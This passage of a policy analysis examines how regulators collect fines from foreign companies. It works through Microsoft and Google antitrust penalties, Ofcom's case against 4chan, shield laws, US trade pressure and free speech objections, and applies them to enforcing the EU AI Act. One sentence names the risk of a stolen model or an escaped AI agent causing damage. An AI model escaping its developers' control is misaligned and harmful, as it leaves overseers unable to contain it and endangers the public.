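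The two sides disagreed about whether the documentation was complete and how much Microsoft could charge for it. An independent trustee examined it for the Commission and found it inadequate. In July 2006 the Commission imposed a penalty of €1.5 million a day for the previous 187 days, or €280.5 million. In 2008 it added €899 million because Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices. A court later cut the 2008 penalty to €860 million. Together, Microsoft's penalties for disobeying the order were more than twice the original fine.

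The dispute resembles one an AI safety regulator might face, because Microsoft's engineers had to do the work in the United States and the Commission had to judge its quality. A developer could submit a safety assessment that the AI Office considers inadequate, then argue for years about what the law requires. The Commission could fine the developer again, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not provide for daily penalties like those that pressured Microsoft.

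The Digital Markets Act provides for daily penalties if a company fails to comply. The July 2026 decisions gave Google 60 days to end both practices or face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover (Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026)). Alphabet's turnover is around $400 billion a year, so the maximum penalty would be about $55 million a day. After 19 days, the total could exceed the original fine.

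In its 2017 Shopping decision, the European Commission fined Google and ordered it to treat rival price comparison services as it treated its own. Google responded by letting rivals bid for places in its shopping displays. Nine years later, the Commission found that Google still favoured several of its own services, including shopping displays, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. The later decision rests on a different law, so it does not prove that Google disobeyed the 2017 order. But neither the fine nor that order settled how Google should rank shopping results.

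Google also objects to the new orders. According to Rao's *Google is facing a $1 billion fine* (2026), it argues that earlier changes to its search results have reduced travel bookings and that the Play Store rules could let apps avoid its safety checks. Regulators nevertheless praised its progress in July, and The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) called further fines unlikely.

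### Why AI developers may behave differently

Antitrust authorities mostly deal with companies that are already large in their markets, because only a dominant company can abuse a dominant position, and dominance usually requires a large market share. The high payment rate therefore partly reflects which companies the authorities fine. The AI Act, by contrast, also covers providers that earn nothing in Europe.

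The antitrust record is a good guide to how Google would treat an AI Act fine, and a reasonable one for OpenAI and Anthropic. All three would probably appeal and either pay provisionally or provide a guarantee. A developer that spends more than it earns might find a guarantee harder to get than Google would, because a bank would want security and Google could offer its large profits.

A developer that releases an open-weight model and has no European income resembles Clearview more than Google, and it has no reason to pay a bank to guarantee a fine. If the developer belongs to a large group with other European business, as Toshiba's switchgear division did, the Commission's chances of collecting depend on whether it can hold the rest of the group liable.

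AI safety cases would also differ from antitrust cases in timing. The Commission opened its Android investigation in April 2015 and finished the case in July 2026. The contracts it objected to were still relevant when it fined Google in 2018, but AI developers replace their leading models within months. A fine that becomes final after eight years can still punish a developer and deter others, but it comes too late to make a particular model safer. For that, the Commission would need the developer to change its conduct during the appeal.

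If Google let only its own engineers use a dangerous model, the European Commission could easily find Google assets in Europe from which to collect a fine, but it would first have to show that the AI Act's duties applied.

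## What happens when the company refuses and its own government takes its side?

Small foreign companies often ignore fines under Britain's Online Safety Act. On 6 October 2026, Griffiths told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers. Only two providers had paid, and they had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total.

Griffiths said that Ofcom had first concentrated on small services that posed particular risks to British users, and that the vast majority of these services were based overseas. Some had incorporated in countries whose company registers reveal little. AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, has only a virtual mailbox in Belize as its registered address, according to City AM's *Ofcom flexes Online Safety Act with ignored fine*. Ofcom fined it £1 million in December 2025 for not checking users'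 ages. MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* reported in March 2026 that the company had missed the deadline to pay.

Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, partly because more of them have assets in Britain. The antitrust record supports this.

Some companies that don't pay still change what they do. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes on what Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee on 20 October. Nine of the 11 had not paid. Four of the offending sites had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged. Blocking protects most British users, though not those who use a VPN, so Ofcom has had more effect than its collection rate suggests. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine on another pornography provider, which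 had by then introduced age checks.

Even the Act's opponents say that most American companies answer Ofcom's letters. Rep. Davidson's office, which is promoting a bill against foreign censorship, reports that Ofcom sent 197 information notices to businesses with American addresses and that almost all quietly complied. Preston Byrne, the American lawyer for 4chan, the message board at the centre of the dispute, says in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) that only four sites refused, all of them his clients. If both are right, about 98% complied. Both want Congress to act, so they have an interest in showing that the notices work. Answering a letter also costs far less than checking every user's age.

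Large companies are cooperating to some extent. X has filed its first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about hate and terror content, according to an October update from Ofcom (2026). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that X has changed its behaviour and that Meta is engaging with Ofcom despite having sued it three times (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

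### 4chan v. Ofcom

People post pictures and comments on 4chan, mostly anonymously. The company says it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States. Ofcom decided that the Act covered the site because 4chan told advertisers it had more than 20 million monthly visitors and that over 7% of its users were British, according to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). That is about 1.4 million British users.

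In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written assessment of the risk that users would come across illegal content. It later asked for the company's worldwide revenue as well. 4chan provided neither. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the penalties that followed:

- In October 2025, £20,000 for ignoring the two requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days.
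- In March 2026, £450,000 for not using age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for leaving required information out of its terms of service.
- From 3 April 2026, up to £800 a day until 1 June if 4chan still did not comply, or at most £48,000.

On 27 August 2025, before the first fine, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in federal court in Washington. They argued that Ofcom had violated their rights to free speech and their protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination (Taylor Wessing, 2025). They also objected that Ofcom had sent its demands by email rather than through the mutual legal assistance treaty between Britain and the United States.

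Ofcom replied that the court had no power to hear the case. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits in American courts, and Ofcom called itself "a foreign state entity" in its motion, quoted in MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025). The forums relied on the Act's exception for commercial activity. According to an article on Mondaq, they argued that only private parties may lawfully moderate content in the United States, so Ofcom was acting commercially.

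Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected that argument and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), he found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do. The forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated the Constitution or whether an American court would enforce its fines.

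But the judge discussed what might happen if Ofcom tried to collect. He wrote that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court refused to enforce a British libel judgment. He added that if the judgment were penal, the forums "may find a receptive audience" even if it did not violate the Constitution.

These remarks don't bind other judges, though Byrne treats them as a clear warning to Ofcom. The constitutional remark also applies only "if indeed" the forums' claims are correct. That is uncertain because most of the March fine was for failing to keep children away from pornography, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The penal rule is a safer defence for 4chan because it does not depend on what the fine was for.

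Yahoo got further in California 20 years earlier because it sued two private French groups, which did not have a government's immunity. An AI developer that wanted an early American ruling against the European Commission would probably be in 4chan's position. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) explains that another statute gives bodies like the Commission equivalent protection. The developer would have to wait until the Commission came to an American court to collect.

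Ofcom won the case but is no closer to collecting the £520,000. When it renewed its demand, 4chan's lawyer, Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. Dawes told the Commons committee that if foreign courts get in the way, "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money." Because 4chan remains in breach, Ofcom can still ask a British court to have the site blocked, though Byrne says his client has "already priced that in".

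### Shield laws

A home state can go further than leaving the matter to its courts by passing a shield law, which stops foreign orders or judgments from taking effect against its residents. Britain passed one of the best-known shield laws against the United States.

In the 1970s the British government objected to American lawsuits over an international uranium cartel, and Parliament responded with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. Ministers can use it to forbid British businesses to obey foreign trade measures or hand over documents. The Act also bars British courts from enforcing damages that a foreign court has multiplied, such as those under American antitrust law, which lets a successful claimant collect three times its loss. Under the Act's "clawback" provision, a British company that has to pay $30 million in an American case for causing a $10 million loss can often sue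 the winner in Britain for the extra $20 million, although it can collect only if the winner has assets there.

In 1983, British ministers used the Act to order British airlines not to cooperate with American antitrust proceedings. The liquidator of Laker Airways had accused British Airways and other airlines in an American court of conspiring to destroy Laker. Britain persuaded the American government to drop a related criminal investigation, which President Reagan closed in November 1984 for foreign policy reasons. But it could not stop the private lawsuit, which the airlines settled the following year.

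The EU has a shield law too. In 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, the EU prohibited European companies from complying with renewed American sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway. It said American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, so American sanctions threatened it far more than EU penalties did. A shield law can protect a company's domestic assets from foreign judgments, but it can't replace the business the company would lose abroad.

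China's rules could affect an AI regulator more directly. Since January 2021, China's commerce ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws whose reach it considers unjustified, and a Chinese company can sue in China if someone else's compliance with such a law causes it a loss. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office asked a developer in Hangzhou for its safety tests, the developer might reply that it needed Beijing's permission.

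American judges have seldom let a company withhold evidence because a foreign law forbids handing it over. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law of this kind did not prevent American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence. The EU's AI Office could take the same view of a Chinese or American law.

The main American shield law is the SPEECH Act of 2010, which limits the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments. The Act followed a lawsuit in London, where a Saudi businessman sued the New York author Rachel Ehrenfeld over a book, though only 23 copies had reached England. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* notes that Congress passed the Act unanimously. A person with a foreign libel judgment against them can ask a federal court to declare it unenforceable.

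### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Two bills before Congress would extend this protection well beyond defamation. Representative Michael Rulli of Ohio introduced the GRANITE Act on 27 August 2026, according to Byrne's *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (2026). The House version has gone to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's *GRANITE Act* (2026)), and the Senate has a companion bill.

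The bill would bar American courts from recognising or enforcing any judgment, fine, order or demand based on a "foreign censorship law". NetChoice, an industry group that supports the bill, says three kinds of law would count: those that target expression because of its content, viewpoint or speaker, those that compel "chilling disclosures", and those that would conflict with the First Amendment if they applied in the United States. Americans could ask a federal court to declare such a judgment unenforceable, and foreign states would lose their immunity in these cases.

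Letting a company in 4chan's position sue the foreign regulator would change the law most, and Judge Contreras said Congress could allow such suits. Barring American courts from collecting foreign fines would add little, because they already refuse to do so. The HOMEFRONT Act would also remove regulators' immunity, according to Byrne's summary of the two bills, quoted by Tsai.

A similar bill in Wyoming would have set damages of at least $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's US-related revenue, whichever was greater. ITIF points out that a state can't override federal immunity law. The bill failed in the Wyoming House on 3 March 2026 (LegiList's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026)).

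Removing immunity carries risks for the United States. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated international law by allowing lawsuits against Germany over its wartime conduct, because states are immune for acts they carry out as sovereigns. Regulating companies is also a sovereign act. Other countries could respond by letting their own companies sue American agencies, which regulate far more conduct abroad than Ofcom does.

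Neither bill would protect an American developer's assets in Europe. If the Commission seized money that an insurer in Munich owed the developer, an American court could declare the fine unenforceable, but that would not get the money back. The developer might win damages, but like the Commission before it, it would have to collect from a defendant whose assets are mostly in another country.

### Tariffs and visa bans

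The American executive branch has other means of pressure, most of which do not require a court. On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum called *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, which said the administration would consider tariffs and other responses to foreign fines, taxes and rules that burden American companies. It also told the US Trade Representative to investigate whether British or EU policies encourage companies to undermine free speech.

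Tariffs put pressure on a regulating state through industries unrelated to the dispute. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would cost about €5.3 billion a year if trade stayed the same. That is almost nine times the €600 million maximum fine on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. American importers would pay part of the tariff, but European carmakers would lose sales and have good reason to ask the Commission whether the fine was worth it.

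The US government can also make it risky for a company to obey foreign rules. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to 13 technology companies about European and British rules. He warned that censoring Americans or weakening their security to satisfy a foreign government might break American law.

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's Digital Services Act, and four leaders of organisations that campaign against hate speech and disinformation. None was a serving regulator, but the bans might still influence an AI Office official who hopes to work in California one day. The U.S. Congress' *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* (2026), which reached the full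 House in April, would write a similar policy into law for foreign officials.

### Did the pressure change any decisions?

The US government's clearest success was getting Canada to drop its digital services tax. Large technology companies, most of them American, were due to make their first payments on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada on 27 June because of the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later.

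Under American pressure, Britain apparently narrowed a demand on Apple to cover only people in Britain. In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that users store online. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers instead of complying. In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* then reported that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users.

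The Commission has delayed decisions but has usually gone ahead with them. According to press reports, it planned to fine Google over its advertising technology on 1 September 2025 but postponed the decision after the EU's trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine four days later. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response, but the Commission kept the fine. In July 2026 it fined Google again, with new American tariffs in prospect.

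In July 2024 the European Commission told X that it appeared to be breaking the Digital Services Act. A year later the *Financial Times* reported that officials had stalled the case during trade talks with Washington. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. It objected that X's blue check marks suggested the company had verified an account when anyone could buy one, that X's public record of advertisements had gaps, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted data.

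It is hard to tell whether the Commission softened this fine. *The New York Times* reported in April 2025 that officials were considering a fine of more than $1 billion. But the maximum is 6% of worldwide turnover, and X's own turnover was probably below $3 billion, which would put the limit under $180 million. A larger fine would have required the Commission to count the turnover of Elon Musk's other companies, and the courts might not have accepted that. The Commission also postponed the part of the investigation about illegal content.

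Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, although none of the three breaches concerned a failure to remove posts. On 16 December, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. The AI Act contains comparable duties on record-keeping and outside access, so the Commission can't assume that Washington will tolerate them just because they don't regulate speech.

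Brazil held out under much heavier pressure. In July 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50% and imposed sanctions on Justice Moraes, the judge who had blocked X. Washington cited his orders to American platforms and the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Moraes's court convicted Bolsonaro in September. Washington removed the tariffs from some Brazilian food products in November and lifted the sanctions on Moraes in December.

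A company may pay a foreign penalty even when its own government objects. In 2014 President Hollande of France complained to President Obama about the penalty American prosecutors were seeking from BNP Paribas, a French bank that had violated American sanctions. Obama said he did not interfere in prosecutions. BNP paid almost $9 billion because it needed access to dollar payments.

These cases suggest that pressure works best on a government that has a lot of trade at stake and can drop a measure by political decision. Brazil's judges and Ofcom don't negotiate trade agreements, but the Commission does, and it also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. That makes those rules more exposed to trade threats than data protection law, which independent authorities enforce. The trade commissioner's objection to the Google fine shows how trade concerns can enter enforcement decisions.

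It is less clear that American pressure weakened the AI Act itself. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower steel tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. But the Commission had already proposed delaying the Act's duties on high-risk systems, and large European companies had asked for a delay that summer. The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and the Commission has since begun using its powers to check that they comply.

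### Who should decide?

The regulating state can argue that a company serving people in a country should follow that country's rules, just as a foreign carmaker must meet local safety standards. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that Ofcom fined the provider of a suicide forum £950,000 after the forum had been linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Any government would struggle to tell the families that the forum was not its concern because the owner lived abroad.

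The home state can reply that the people who run such a site never went to Britain and can't vote there. If every country could impose duties on every website its residents visit, a small operator would have to know the laws of nearly 200 states, and some of those laws would be far worse than Britain's. Russia's order to restore a sanctioned owner's YouTube channel rested on the same basic claim, that a platform must obey the law wherever people use it.

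RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act protects people in Britain and does not require a platform to restrict what people elsewhere can see. Byrne accepts that Britain has "the sovereign right" to block 4chan but rejects any duty on an American company to help. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds, and is mostly about who has to protect people in Britain. For a message board, this matters little to users, since Britain can protect most of them by blocking the site.

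Blocking a developer's website is a much weaker answer to the risks that AI safety rules address, because a stolen model or an escaped agent can still do damage in the country that blocked the site. Since the regulating state has no good alternative within its own borders, it has a stronger reason than Ofcom did to demand precautions at the company's headquarters.

A better objection from the home government is that a security rule covering a developer's whole business affects Americans as much as Europeans, and Americans had no part in making it. That objection is weaker if the developer's home jurisdiction requires something similar, as California does for some of the largest developers. The dispute would then be about how closely a foreign regulator may check the developer's security work.

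### Do free speech arguments cover testing and security?

Most American opposition to foreign internet rules relies on free speech arguments. How well those arguments apply to AI rules depends on what the rules require.

| Requirement | Free speech objection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a chatbot from expressing certain opinions | Strong | The rule targets content |
| Publish a report on how the developer defines hate speech | Fairly strong | The company has to speak on a disputed public issue |
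| Give a regulator the results of hacking tests | Weak | The results are facts about what a product can do |
| Keep a dangerous model's weights unpublished | Disputed | Publishing code is partly speech |
| Protect weights from theft | Very weak | Nobody has to say anything or keep silent |

The second row comes from *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a dispute over a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. A developer could cite that decision to challenge a duty to publish its views on harmful chatbot answers. The decision would be harder to use against a duty to report confidentially on whether a model can break into computers.

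American courts have also considered whether code is speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for copying encrypted films was speech. It still upheld an order for a magazine to take the program down, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A court might treat an order not to publish the weights of a model that helps people make weapons the same way. The developer would have a stronger case if the regulator objected to the model's political views.

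The GRANITE Act would probably work similarly, except for its clause on "chilling disclosures". A developer might argue that the clause covers the AI Office's requests for internal safety documents, because researchers will write less frankly if they expect a foreign official to read them. A judge would have to decide whether Congress meant the clause to cover such requests. The bill would almost certainly not cover a duty to protect model weights from theft.

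The US government would also struggle to argue that safety testing is censorship, since it has asked developers for access to their most capable models before release. Its security objection is more convincing, because a foreign agency that can examine a model's weights could leak them, lose them to hackers or use what it learns against the United States. If the Commission demanded access for an inspection, the Commerce Department could forbid the developer from granting it with an export order like the one on Mythos.

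The developer would then have to break one government's law to obey the other's. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach, so the developer could argue that its breach was neither. It would have a good chance of avoiding a fine if it had applied for a licence and been refused. The Commission could accept test results that Washington was willing to release, or send its evaluators to work on the developer's premises with American consent. If neither was enough, the Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model from Europe, which no export law would prevent.
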